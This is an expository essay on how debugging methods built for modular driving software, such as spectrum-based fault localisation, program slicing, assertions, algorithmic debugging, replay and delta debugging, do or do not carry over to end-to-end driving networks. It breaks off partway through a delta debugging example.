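# Debugging End-to-End Driving Networks with Methods Built for Modular Software

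## Modular and end-to-end driving systems, and what debugging means for each

An automated driving system is software that perceives the road, makes decisions and steers a vehicle without a human driver. For a long time, engineers built it as a modular stack, in which separate programs for perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control pass messages to each other. Several companies have since moved towards an end-to-end network, a single jointly trained neural network that maps sensor input to a trajectory or controls. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) trace that move through Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, the carmaker Rivian's platform and the emerging robotaxi services. Debugging means finding and removing the defect behind a wrong behaviour, and its methods developed around the modular design.

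Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that many debugging techniques assume access to a system's internal modules, "an assumption only valid for module-based architectures". They describe end-to-end systems as black boxes for which debugging "largely mirrors generic neural network analysis" and yields little insight specific to driving. Either part of this argument could be wrong without the other. General network analysis might work well enough even if methods made for modules fail on a network, or some of those methods might still work on one.

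Shaw and colleagues did not test either half of this claim. They made it in the background section of a mapping study (a survey that charts what research exists) to justify the study's scope. They searched for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025, got 6,641 hits, screened the 2,000 most relevant and kept 15. They excluded end-to-end systems because they considered modular ones easier to explain and more important in industry. The 15 papers are therefore good evidence of how people debug modular stacks but provide no evidence of how people debug end-to-end networks. The point about industry is also already dated, because companies now put end-to-end systems on the road.

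### Failures, faults and four debugging tasks

A failure is wrong behaviour, such as a car not braking as it approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane. A fault is the defect in code, weights, data or settings that causes the failure. Many different faults could cause this one, such as a filter that discards radar echoes from stationary objects or a training set in which the vehicle ahead nearly always moves, and someone watching from outside the car could not tell which was responsible. Debugging is the search for the fault after testing has recorded the failure.

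Shaw and colleagues divide debugging into four tasks. In one of them, scenario simplification, an engineer starts with the set of things in the scene, *E*, and looks for a minimal subset with which the failure still occurs. If the engineer deletes the oncoming lorry, two cyclists and a row of parked cars, and the car still drives into the stopped vehicle, none of the deleted objects is necessary for the failure. The engineer can also remove frames instead of objects, keeping only those in which the failure develops.

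Fault localisation applies the same idea to the system. Shaw and colleagues treat the system as a set of structural elements, *C*, which may be modules, files or lines of code, and look for a minimal subset whose presence the failure depends on. The result can be coarse (the planning module), finer (one message that the perception module sent at one moment) or exact (a line of code or a parameter). Explanation is a human-readable account of why the failure occurs and how it spreads through the system. Repair is a minimal set of changes to the faulty elements after which the failure no longer occurs. Read strictly, this definition would accept a repair that introduced other failures, though elsewhere in the study Shaw and colleagues describe the repair of a driving system's parameters as correcting its behaviour without introducing new faults.

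Localisation and repair both depend on *C*. For a modular stack, an engineer can list its elements. An end-to-end network is, roughly, one very large file of numbers and a short program that does arithmetic with them, so localising the fault to that file isn't useful. New research on localisation also still focuses on source code. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (2026), published after the period covered by the mapping study, describes a method that uses the trace of a failed drive to narrow the fault down to the code responsible. The paper criticises older tools as too vague because they name only the faulty module.

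### A modular stack, message by message

Zoox (2026), whose robotaxis are driverless, lists five software functions: localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. Such a stack would handle the approach to the stopped vehicle roughly as follows.

The perception module turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects. One entry might be a stationary car, 4.5 metres long and 60 metres ahead. Localisation supplies the self-driving car's own position and heading, which show that the stationary car is in its lane and not on the hard shoulder. Prediction forecasts what each object will do, in this case stay where it is for the next few seconds. The planning module uses all of this to produce a trajectory, a series of timed positions that should end with the self-driving car stopped behind the stationary one. Control converts the trajectory into steering and brake commands.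 The cycle then repeats with new sensor data.

If the car does not brake for a stopped vehicle, the engineer can read the logged messages in sequence to find where the error arose. The entry for the vehicle may be missing, or it may give a speed of 12 metres per second. If perception was right, the forecast may have wrongly predicted that the vehicle would pull away. If the forecast was also right, the planner may still have produced a trajectory through the vehicle. Aurora, a developer of automated driving software, publishes a similar series of questions for an error at a traffic light, asking whether the system missed the signal, misread its state, mispredicted what other drivers would do, or chose the wrong behaviour. Engineers can answer each question because each step produces output that a person can compare with the scene.

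Debugging a modular system is still hard. Shaw and colleagues point out that the modules run hundreds or thousands of times during one scenario, and that each output influences the sensor data that comes next. A small error upstream may surface only much later, in another module. There may also be more than one path to check. Zoox runs an additional collision checker with its own perception and algorithms, so after a collision with a stopped vehicle, engineers would also need to find out why that checker did not intervene.

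### One network from camera to trajectory

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights are fixed after training, but the lists passed between layers, called activations, change with every input.

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), described an end-to-end network at full scale. The cars have seven or eight cameras. Thirty seconds of their video, together with the route and the car's own motion, could come to about two billion tokens (small pieces of input), which the network has to reduce to roughly two, the next steering and the next acceleration. The software no longer has a separate perception step that lists vehicles and road boundaries. When such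 a car fails to brake, the engineer has the video, the weights, the activations and the output command, but not necessarily a line that reads "car, 60 metres ahead, speed zero". That information may be spread over thousands of activations, or the network may never have computed it.

Tesla had stayed with the modular approach, Elluswamy said, because it was "so much easier to debug". One reason he gave for abandoning it was that nobody had managed to code well when a car should brake late and hard for an obstacle and when it should brake early and gently, since the right choice depends on speed and situation. Another was that the interface between perception and planning discarded information the planner could have used. Both reasons concern how well the car drives, and addressing them does not make failures easier to trace.

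Nobody writes a rule about stopped vehicles into an end-to-end driving network. In imitation learning, the most common way to train one, a program feeds the network recordings of human driving, compares its output with what the human did, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference, working backwards from the output through all the layers. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known weakness of this method. A network that strays a little from what the human drivers did gets into situations that are rare in the recordings, where it performs worse, so its errors compound. For example, competent drivers seldom approach a stopped vehicle much too fast, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do after braking late.

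Training can include more than imitation. Tesla's August 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), mention an upgraded stage of reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and reward. This stage is another place where the fault an engineer is tracing could have originated.

Driving is also a closed loop, because what the car does now changes what its cameras record a moment later. An open-loop test leaves out this feedback and compares planned trajectories with a recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens it to stepping into a video replay, in which the other traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In the stopped-vehicle example, the human in the recording braked, so the network under test never has to deal with the scene that its own failure to brake would have produced. Elluswamy likewise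 warned that open-loop results "might look amazing" yet not carry over to actual driving.

### The mixed form, and what is on the road

Most current designs lie somewhere between these two, and definitions of "end-to-end" differ. Shaw and colleagues call a system end-to-end if it consists entirely of machine-learning models. Guan and colleagues use the term for a system that developers optimise as a whole, as a learned policy or differentiable system, towards a final driving action or plan, whatever its internal structure. Five learned modules that developers train separately would count as end-to-end under the first definition but not the second. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports an interview in which Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said that the phrase describes a way of training, not an architecture. His description is more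 useful for debugging because it leaves open the question that matters to the engineer, which is whether there is anything to inspect between the camera and the trajectory.

Many end-to-end networks, including the much-cited research network UniAD, also produce readable intermediate outputs, such as detected objects or predicted motion. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, and that also produce explicit objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a similar design at General Motors, where the component that generates the trajectory receives the decoded objects and map along with the embeddings. These readable outputs do not fully replace the message log of a modular system, because the trajectory also depends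 on the embeddings. A stopped vehicle may appear correctly in the object list while the trajectory runs straight through it.

Judging by what the companies published in 2025 and 2026, Zoox has the most clearly modular system. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) also describes perception, planning and actuation layers that engineers develop and refine independently, although the company mentions blending in some end-to-end learning. Tesla is the clearest example of a company using a single network. Wayve, a British developer, also presents its system as a single network, though Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram and could not find out what it does.

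The rest mix the two approaches in different ways. Waymo trains its model end to end, keeps the readable objects, and has a separate layer check every trajectory before the car follows it. NVIDIA announced driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which an end-to-end stack does the core driving and a classical safety stack runs in parallel. Torc, which develops automated lorries, trains perception, prediction and planning together but keeps them as distinct modules with outputs that engineers can inspect.

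A safety layer of this sort may well prevent the crash, but it does little to show why the network proposed a bad trajectory. Agarwal says that guardrails around an end-to-end model improve safety but leave the model about as hard to inspect and validate as before. Agarwal, Waymo and Torc all hold that a pure end-to-end network is hard to understand or debug, and all three are promoting a mixed design. Elluswamy, who is promoting a single network, replied that Tesla can prompt the same network to output objects, 3D occupancy or an explanation in plain language. Engineers need evidence beyond a company's description of its own product to judge how far to trust such outputs.

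### Two senses of "black box"

People on both sides of this argument use "black box" to mean two different things. One is a lack of access, as when an accident investigator has the car but not the software and can see only inputs and outputs. This meaning applies whether or not the system uses neural networks. Zoox's modular stack, for example, is a black box to anyone outside Zoox who cannot read its messages.

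The developer of an end-to-end network can read every weight, rerun the failed case, and record or overwrite any activation, but doesn't know which of these numbers, if any, represent the stopped vehicle. Shaw and colleagues call end-to-end systems black boxes. Debugging is mostly the developer's job, so the relevant sense is that the network's values are visible but hard to interpret.

Access to a network's internals can be of little use without a way to interpret them. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that a test car at the robotaxi developer Motional, running an experimental learned planner, repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. They owned the planner and could have printed out every number in it, but the display of an extra onboard network revealed the cause. That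 network forces the planner's decisions through named concepts, and it showed "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" when no such vehicle was there. This error is the opposite of the one made by the car that fails to brake.

Engineers can still examine and change internal values whose meaning is unknown. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) identified internal features of end-to-end driving models that they associated with erroneous behaviour. They suppressed these features one at a time and measured better scores for collision avoidance and traffic-light compliance without any retraining. This method requires access to the model's internals. However, they describe the usual practice as repeated rounds of collecting data and retraining, "guided mainly by best guesses".

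## What a debugging method needs from the system

Motzkus and Bernhard could suppress features inside a driving network and measure the effect without a full account of what those features meant. Most debugging methods for ordinary software demand more from a system than that. Whether a method carries over to an end-to-end network depends on which of these five demands it makes:

- An engineer can read results inside the system, such as the object list that perception sends to planning.
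- An engineer can replace such a result with another value and let the run continue.
- Each result has a known meaning and an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a given output is right or wrong.
- A correct value exists to put in the place of a wrong one.
- Different runs exercise different parts of the system.

An oracle that can reject a wrong result can't necessarily supply the correct one, which is often harder. For example, a few lines of code can detect that a trajectory passes through a parked lorry, but they don't produce the trajectory the planner should have chosen.

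### Scoring code by the tests that run it

Spectrum-based fault localisation compares the parts of a program that run in failing tests with the parts that run in passing tests. Jones, Harrold and Stasko introduced the best-known version, Tarantula, in 2002 in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, where they coloured each statement according to the passed and failed tests that ran it. If *f* of the *F* failing tests and *p* of the *P* passing tests run a line, its score is

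score = (*f* / *F*) / (*f* / *F* + *p* / *P*)

A line that runs only in failing tests scores 1, and a line that runs only in passing tests scores 0. The engineer reads the highest-scoring lines first.

*Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the score with a short function that should return the middle of three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One assignment sets the result *m* to *y* instead of *x*, so the function returns 1 instead of 2 for the inputs 2, 1 and 3. That test fails, and five others pass.

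| Line of code | Failing tests that run it (of 1) | Passing tests that run it (of 5) | Tarantula score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return m` | 1 | 5 | 0.500 |
| `if (x < y)` | 1 | 3 | 0.625 |
| `else if (x < z)` | 1 | 2 | 0.714 |
| `m = y` (faulty) | 1 | 1 | 0.833 |
| `if (x > y)` | 0 | 2 | 0.000 |

The faulty line's score is (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/5), or about 0.83. It is below 1 because one of the five passing tests, with inputs 3, 3 and 5, also runs the line. In that test, *x* and *y* are equal, so the wrong assignment happens to give the right answer.

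Nobody has to know what a line means to compute this. The engineer needs a verdict for each test and a record of which lines ran, and both are easy to get for an end-to-end network in a simulator. The trouble is that the record is always the same. A network's inference code, the program that applies the weights to the camera images, goes through the same steps for every input. Suppose that an engineer simulates 1,000 drives and 40 of them fail. The line that multiplies the activations of the twelfth layer by their weights runs in all 40 failing drives and in all 960 passing ones, so its score is

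(40/40) / (40/40 + 960/960) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Every other line gets the same score. It would still be 0.5 if only one drive had failed, or 400, because both fractions equal 1 whatever happens on the road. The score therefore gives no information about the fault, and it does not mean that the line has a 50% chance of being faulty. A line with a real mistake, such as swapped colour channels, would get the same score as the rest. Scoring the weights instead of the lines does not help in an ordinary network, because every weight takes part in every calculation.

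In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested a set of neural networks that included networks for steering a car. In most of the set, a single random input was enough to run 100% of the code.

Many networks are partial exceptions because they contain neurons whose activation function turns every negative value into zero. Pei and colleagues point out that a network has no explicit branches, but a neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the neurons after it. An engineer can therefore record whether each neuron was active instead of whether each line ran. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, a single input that ran all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, where a neuron counted as active if its output exceeded a chosen threshold.

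How much neuron activation varies between inputs depends on the network. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two inputs activated every neuron in a small network for reading handwritten digits, because most of its neurons fire for most inputs. A neuron that fires in every run scores 0.5, the same as a line of inference code.

Expert routing is the other exception. A mixture-of-experts network contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of the input to only a few of them. Different inputs then really do use different weights. But a drive contains thousands of camera frames and each frame many pieces, so most experts may well run at least once in every drive. The engineer would have to score short stretches of driving, or count how often each expert runs. A high score would then point to a subnetwork with perhaps millions of weights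 and no stated job. (Suspiciousness scores for individual neurons come up again with the other methods for a network's internal features.)

A debugging method can also look for variation outside the network. In *VoxelSBFL*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms controlled by networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They divided the space around the robot into small cubes and treated each cube the gripper passed through as a line of code that had run. Using 96,000 simulated attempts to pick something up, they tested how well the resulting scores separated failures from successes. The best scoring formulas reached 0.704 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.655 for the strongest competing measure.

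A similar map for a car might show that failures cluster on the approach to one kind of junction, which would help an engineer choose what to test or what data to collect. But the set of elements, *C*, would then consist of places, and ranking places cannot identify the faulty part of the network.

Engineers may lose less here than it seems, because spectrum-based localisation is not very accurate on ordinary code either. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, ran it on 310 real bugs in Python programs. The developers' fix had changed the top-ranked line in only about 15% of cases. In 72% of cases there was just one failing test, and coverage cannot separate the many lines that this test runs.

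Repair tools built on language models now mostly skip the ranking. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, 2026) describes tools in which the model searches the code, opens files and infers the bug's location from what it reads. Such a tool can work without a large set of varied tests, but it relies on code whose names and structure reveal its purpose. The names and structure in a driving network's inference code are readable, but they describe matrix multiplication rather than driving.

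### Following dependencies backwards

Program slicing starts from the wrong output and collects the statements that influenced it. Mark Weiser introduced it around 1980, after noticing that programmers already debug this way in their heads. One statement depends on another if it uses a value the other computed, or if the other is a condition that decided whether it ran. A static slice covers every run the program could make, while a dynamic slice covers only the run that failed and is usually much smaller.

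In the function that finds the middle number, the engineer starts at the line that returns *m* and looks up which assignment last set *m* in the failing run. That assignment is faulty, so the search ends after one step and requires no passing tests.

Soremekun and colleagues compared slicing with statistical scores such as Tarantula on 457 bugs in C programs. In programs with one fault, an engineer following the dynamic slice would have to read 21% of the code on average, compared with 26% using the best statistical formula. Checking the formula's five top-ranked lines first and then switching to the slice reduced the average to 15%.

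Slicing needs readable dependencies, and it saves work only if most of the program is irrelevant to the output in question. A modular stack largely meets both conditions. The log links a brake command to one trajectory, the trajectory to a forecast and an object list, and the object list to certain sensor data. Inside each module, the slice leaves out code that did not run or did not affect the message. However, the slice also extends back in time, because perception keeps track of objects from earlier frames and what the camera sees now depends on how the car steered before. A strict slice can therefore reach back to the start of the drive.

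The dependencies in an end-to-end network are also readable, but there are far too many. Each value in a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before it. After a few layers, the braking command depends on nearly every weight and on pixels from all over the image. The engineer can drop the units that were at zero in the failed run, but many will remain. A measure of how strongly each remaining unit influenced the output would help, but a slice records only whether it had any influence.

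### Judging results inside the system

An assertion is a check that a programmer adds to a program to report violations while it runs. In a driving stack, one assertion might require that a tracked vehicle's speed never jumps by 12 metres per second between two frames. Assertions need results that an engineer can read and interpret, and an oracle for at least one property of those results. They do not need other runs, or a correct value to replace the wrong one.

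Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, built oracles for the modules of Pylot, a driving stack, in a simulator. The difficult part was to avoid blaming one module for another's mistake, and they dealt with it by taking each module's input into account:

- For perception, the oracle compares the detected objects with the real ones in the simulator and gives nearby objects more weight.
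- For prediction, it compares the forecast with what the other vehicle actually did, after shifting the vehicle's real path by perception's position error.
- For planning, it counts the points at which the planned trajectory hits an object, taking the objects and their future paths as the earlier modules reported them.
- For control, it compares the planned position and speed with those the car reached a moment later.

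These rules miss some faults. A planner that stopped for no reason on an empty road would pass the planning check because it would not hit anything. But the rules are possible only because everyone agrees on what an object list or a trajectory should represent.

An alarm from such an oracle does not establish what caused a failure. Wang and colleagues took 100 drives that had gone well and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. With moderate errors, the system failed in only 6% of runs for perception, 17% for prediction and 15% for planning. Of 363 failures produced by two older testing tools, they could not attribute 237 to a single module, typically because several modules had made errors before the collision. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, add that an abnormal result late in the chain may come from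 an earlier fault.

Algorithmic debugging, which Ehud Shapiro introduced in 1982, turns this kind of judgement into a search. The debugger records a run as a tree that lists each computation with its inputs, its result and the smaller computations it used. The programmer then answers questions, which always concern whether a result is correct for the given inputs (*Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, 2011). The search ends at a computation whose result is wrong although the smaller computations it used all gave correct results. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version for logic programs. A step that derives a conclusion *H* from premises *B*₁ to *B*ₖ is faulty if all the premises are true under the intended meaning of the program and *H* is not.

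When the car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, the control command is right for the trajectory that control received, and the trajectory is right for an object list with no vehicle in it. But the camera images clearly show a vehicle, so the object list is wrong and the fault is in perception.

The faulty module can be harder to identify in real cases. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai et al., 2024) discusses the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, which hit a woman pushing a bicycle. Perception kept changing its classification of her, each change erased the record of her movement, and the forecast of her path was wrong. The wrong forecast alone does not make the prediction module faulty, because it may have been reasonable for the input the module received.

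Shaw and colleagues doubt that algorithmic debugging can scale to driving, because the tree would be too large for a person to assess. The difficulty of each question may be a bigger problem than the number of questions. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, 13 answers are enough to single out one computation among 8,000. But the individual questions are hard, because a single planning message can contain more than a thousand numbers, according to Wan and colleagues.

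A language model might answer some of the debugger's questions in place of the programmer. Qiu and colleagues gave a model this role in debugging programs for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and with this method GPT-5.5 solved 98.33% of the public evaluation set within two attempts per puzzle. The steps the model had to judge were named rules about shapes and positions. Messages in a modular stack also consist of named quantities, so a similar method could plausibly work there.

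In an end-to-end network, a person or language model checking each step would have to judge whether one list of several thousand numbers is the right result for another, and they have no basis for doing so. They can compare the network's trajectory with the scene, but this only shows them the failure they started with. Assertions have the same limit. An engineer can check the trajectory and any detected objects or forecasts the network also produces, but nobody can say what value the 4,017th activation in layer 30 should have when the vehicle ahead is stationary. The engineer could record each activation's normal range over many good drives and flag values outside it, but an unusual value may be right for an unusual scene.

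### Replacing a result and running the case again

Counterfactual replacement means rerunning a failed case with one part's output replaced by another value, to see whether the failure disappears. A simple form used in ordinary software is predicate switching, which *A Hybrid Approach to Fine-grained Automated Fault Localization* (2021) lists among the methods that alter a program's state during a failing test. The debugger reverses the outcome of one condition so that the program takes the other branch. A condition has only two outcomes, so choosing the replacement is trivial. Most data values have far more alternatives, and *FPA-FL* (2017) warns that replacement methods may therefore scale badly to large programs.

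To debug a driving stack, an engineer has to replace a suspicious message with the one a faultless module would have sent. Wan and colleagues explain that deleting the message doesn't work because the next module needs it as input. The deletion disrupts that module as well, so the engineer learns little from the rerun about the original failure. A simulator can supply the replacement because it placed every vehicle in the scene and tracks where each one is.

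A developer can overwrite a value inside an end-to-end network with a line or two of code, but choosing the replacement is harder. It can be zero, the average over many drives, or, in activation patching, the value from a different run. These replacements show whether the activation influences the trajectory, but not that its original value was wrong. For example, a replacement that made the car brake for everything would also make it brake for the stopped vehicle, and the failure would disappear without anyone having found the fault.

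It is not clear that an activation inside the network has a correct value. Imitation learning sets a target only for the network's final output. Swapping two units in a layer, together with the weights into and out of them, reorders the layer's numbers without changing how the network drives. The scene does not determine the correct numbers inside a network the way it determines what a correct object list must contain. An engineer could call any activation correct if it leads to a good trajectory, but many different values would qualify, and the definition would add nothing to a check of the trajectory itself.

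### One verdict for thousands of executions

These methods are hard to apply to modular stacks too, mainly because each test gives one verdict for the whole drive. According to Wan and colleagues, the components of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, usually run at least 10 times a second and some run 100 times, which can produce more than 100 messages per second. A 30-second test would then produce over 3,000 messages but only one result, such as "collision".

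Tarantula is as useless for whole modules as it is for a network. Perception, prediction, planning and control run in every drive, whether it passes or fails, so they all score 0.5. The code that runs inside a module does vary, and Zheng and colleagues describe how Apollo chooses a different series of planning tasks for following a lane than for crossing a junction. But many drives include both, and an engineer cannot tell from a record of whether a line ran at some point in 30 seconds which tenth of a second it caused the failure in, among the hundreds of times it worked properly.

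The damage may also become visible only later. Chip designers have the same problem, which Tang, Mu and colleagues (2026) address in *Pecker*. In a circuit with memory, a faulty line can store a wrong value in one clock cycle while the output first goes wrong in the next, so the usual scores in spectrum-based localisation point to whatever ran when the error appeared. Their tool estimates the minimum number of cycles that an error from each line needs to reach the output, goes back that far, and discards everything after that point, where stored errors may have corrupted other results. It ranked the faulty line first for 21 of 41 bugs and among the top five for 35.

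A driving stack also stores values, such as in its record of tracked objects. In the tests that Zheng and colleagues used, up to five seconds passed between the faulty behaviour and the failure, which is 50 executions of a module that runs 10 times a second. Copying the method from chip design would still be difficult, because Tang and colleagues could compute their delays from a complete graph of the circuit, whereas part of the driving loop runs through the tyres, the road and other people's reactions.

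The statistical methods also need both passing and failing runs, and an engineer may have only one recording of one failure. Zheng and colleagues left spectrum-based localisation out of their comparison for this reason. A simulator can produce variants of the failed drive, which delta debugging also uses to narrow down the scene. Module oracles like those for Pylot help more directly because they classify each execution as passing or failing, instead of the whole drive. Such oracles are possible in a modular stack, but they depend on knowing what each message means.

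### What a network's developer lacks

The table compares the two designs from the point of view of a developer with full access.

| Method | What it needs | Modular stack | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-based localisation | A verdict per run; parts that run in some tests only | Partly: code varies, whole modules do not | Not for code; partly for units that switch off and for experts |
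| Program slicing | Readable dependencies, with few relevant to each output | Yes, though the loop lengthens the slice | Readable, but nearly everything is relevant |
| Assertions | Readable results with a meaning and an oracle | Yes | Only for the trajectory and any intermediate outputs |
| Algorithmic debugging | An oracle for every step, given its inputs | Possible, but the messages are long | Only for the network as a whole |
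| Counterfactual replacement | Replaceable results and correct values for them | Yes, in a simulator | Replacement works, but correct values are missing |

This developer can read and replace a network's internal values, and may even find this easier than in a stack of separate programs that each expect messages in a certain format. But the developer lacks meanings and oracles for those values, and correct values to replace them with.

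These three gaps are closely related. If an engineer knew that a certain activation represented the distance to the vehicle ahead, a simulator could supply the true distance, and comparing the two would serve as an oracle. But the activation would also have to represent that distance in the failed case. An activation that tracks the distance closely in daylight might track something else at night, and the engineer would then be checking it against the wrong quantity.

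## Reproducing the failure and finding what in the scene triggers it

An engineer can run the whole system and check how the drive ends without knowing what the network's internal values should be. Several debugging steps need only this, so they work for both modular stacks and end-to-end networks. The engineer reproduces the failure, then removes things from the scene until only those that trigger it remain. Related methods measure which parts of the camera images the planned trajectory depends on.

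### Replaying the failed drive

The simplest replay feeds the recorded sensor data back into the same version of the software on an office computer. If the software plans the same bad trajectory as it did in the car, the engineer can study that moment as often as necessary. But a recording can't show what would have happened without, say, the oncoming lorry. To find out, the engineer has to rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the software drive.

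Sensor data may not be enough even for the simple replay. Minnerup, Lenz and colleagues (2016), in *Debugging Autonomous Driving Systems Using Serialized Software Components*, list other influences on a driving component, including timing, randomness, the operating system and communication with other components. If the engineer replays only the inputs, the component's internal state can drift from what it was in the car. The team therefore saved the complete state of a trajectory planner they were developing in a project with Audi just before each planning cycle. In a seven-minute simulation, the saved states took 10 MB, compared with 812 MB for a recording of the planner's inputs.

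In one case, a test team reported that the car was driving less smoothly than usual. The log showed that the planner had used the wrong starting acceleration. Minnerup and colleagues loaded the state from just before that cycle, went through the code line by line and found a faulty interpolation function. After they corrected it, they ran the same saved state again and the error did not recur. Replaying the inputs might not have reproduced the error, because a timing difference of a few milliseconds was enough to make it disappear.

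An end-to-end network also has a state if it remembers earlier camera frames. Its developer can save that memory as arrays of numbers, together with the weights, the camera images, the route and the car's own motion. Some networks also use random numbers to produce their output, and the developer has to save those too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies a robot arm whose network turns random noise into movements, so the same scene and instruction can lead to a successful grasp in one run and a failed one in the next.

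Once all of this is restored, a single decision of the network should be about as reproducible as one cycle of the Audi planner. Unlike with the planner, though, an engineer who then steps through the network's code will find correct matrix multiplications and no faulty interpolation function.

### Why reruns in a simulator differ

A closed-loop rerun is harder to reproduce because the simulator adds its own variation. Many driving simulators run on game engines, which are designed to put smooth graphics ahead of repeatability. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports that when identical scenarios were repeated in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, cars and pedestrians strayed by up to 59 cm from their average paths. The deviations stayed within 1 cm only if the computer ran at no more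 than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

One cause is the time step, the interval after which the simulator recalculates every position. Some engines base it on how long the previous frame took to draw, so the simulated physics can change slightly when the computer is busy. Another cause is thread scheduling, which determines the order in which parallel calculations finish. That order can affect the result. Computers round after every addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*) in the last digit. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding is harmless by itself, because the same calculation in the same order always produces the same error.

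Small differences can change the outcome because driving is a closed loop. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran the end-to-end network TransFuser++ ten times on each of 128 CARLA scenarios. They kept the network deterministic, yet the number of traffic violations varied between runs in 40 scenarios. In one scenario, the car driven by the network met a red car at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it got through safely, hit the red car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then caused several collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that slight differences in the vehicles' positions caused this.

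Some of the variation was in how CARLA counted collisions rather than in the driving. In the scenario with the most varied results, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions, probably because of a bug in its collision sensor. Osikowicz and colleagues found no variation in 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, although they had to use a different driving network there. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports much higher rates of inconsistent results than the CARLA study, up to 74% of tests in some configurations.

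A modular stack adds timing differences between its modules. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of the Apollo stack were not fully reproducible under identical settings, mainly because Apollo itself is nondeterministic. A single network with fixed weights has fewer components that can vary between runs, so it may be easier to debug at this stage.

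A failure from the road may also not reappear in the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping network that completed a test in one simulator and failed the same test in two others. If the failure does not reappear, the engineer cannot conclude that it was a fluke, because the simulated images or physics may lack whatever triggered it.

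### How many reruns a verdict needs

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that *k* reruns all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*k*. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure again, an engineer needs nine reruns if it occurs in 30% of runs and 29 if it occurs in 10%.

The same calculation applies to checking whether a failure is gone. With 95% confidence, ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and thirty rule out only those above about 10%, which is still a high rate for collisions.

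Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and at least ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. They also advise adding runs when a scenario's results vary widely.

### Removing road users from the scene

Once the failure is reproducible, the engineer can look for the smallest scene that still produces it. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for program inputs, automates this search. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* gives the procedure in formal terms. Applied to road users, it works like this:

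1. Split the road users into *n* groups of roughly equal size, starting with *n* = 2.
2. Run the scene with each group alone. If the failure occurs, keep only that group and start again with *n* = 2.
3. If no group alone produces the failure, run the scene with each group left out in turn. If the failure still occurs, delete that group for good and continue with *n* − 1 groups, but never fewer than two.
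4. If that doesn't help either, double *n*, up to one group per road user, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when each group is a single road user and no further deletion preserves the failure.

Suppose that a car runs into a stopped vehicle in a scene with eight other road users. They are a cyclist (1), the stopped vehicle (2), an oncoming lorry (3), a second cyclist (4), a parked car (5), a pedestrian (6), a van driving ahead (7) and a car behind (8). The van hides the stopped vehicle and changes lanes at the last moment. Without the van, the self-driving car would have braked in time. The engineer doesn't know this yet, and delta debugging proceeds as follows:

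| Road users left | Groups | New runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | 2 | Neither half produces the failure |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | 6 | No pair alone produces it, but it survives without 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 | 1 | It survives without 5 and 6 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 2 | 0 | Earlier runs already cover both pairs |
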